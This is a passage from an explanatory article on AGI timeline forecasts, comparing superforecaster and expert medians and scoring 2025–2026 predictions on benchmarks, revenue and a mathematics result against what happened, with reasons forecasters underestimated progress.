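| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Arrives before 2100 | 2047 |

The dates in the last two rows assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which makes them earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. The typical panellist gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, so the overall chance reaches 50% only at the date by which 62.5% of the pre-2100 probability has accumulated. That date is later than the conditional median. The AI Futures Project's dates are also earlier than an unconditional forecast would be, because they assume no deliberate slowdown.

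Different definitions don't fully explain the gap between these forecasts. TED-AI is at least as demanding as the institute's AGI, yet Lifland and his colleagues give it a substantial chance of arriving before 2028, two decades before the panel's median. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's mathematics results and METR's report, so its next round should show how much of the gap was due to old information.

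Superforecasters' records don't settle the question either. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study which found that they could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. The study doesn't show whether they can judge events 20 years away. AI systems have since caught up with them on short-range questions, and in September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. No human or AI system has yet shown comparable skill over decades.

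### How the forecasts scored

Short-range forecasts can at least be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores other people's predictions from 2025 and his own, most of his own having been made for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
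| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

He had not expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath until 2030, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most, and AI experts did better. Company leaders mostly overestimated it, but not by much. Advances they expected in six months usually took six to 18. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

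Forecasters' worst miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and the median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than two years after the survey. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted it in July 2025, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* quotes the mathematician Alain Connes as saying in 2000 that the prize problems were "totally inaccessible to computers".

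A sound forecaster with a median of 2054 would still give some chance to 2026, so one early result doesn't prove that the median was wrong. Several misses in the same direction are much stronger evidence of poor forecasting.

Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last or fall back to the older one, so he often forecast something halfway between. That was sensible given the uncertainty, but the fast trend continued. He also says he gave too little weight to the possibility of further acceleration.

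His second explanation is that he misjudged gains at low benchmark scores. Going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like going from 10% to 12%. Under the S-shaped formula behind the ECI, if a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in one period and its ability keeps growing at the same rate, its score reaches 8%, 15%, 26% and 42% over the next four periods. Someone who adds two points each time would expect 12% after those four periods. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both errors, and he says his forecasts were more accurate after that.

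The AI Digest respondents predicted some 2025 results accurately and misjudged others. At the start of the year, they forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 40% by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that it was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a test of machine-learning research. Their forecasts were too low on cybersecurity (62% against 82%) and slightly too high on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified (88% against 81%). They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined revenue of $16 billion a year, but the companies reached $30.4 billion.

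Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted these results about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. The two groups disagree mainly about what high benchmark scores will lead to, and neither should change its dates much after a score that both expected.

Slow forecasts have held up best on AI's effects outside the industry. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. However, the lack of a large change in GDP and employment is weak evidence that AGI will arrive late, because Todd expected an ordinary economy in 2026 along with a significant chance of AGI by 2030.
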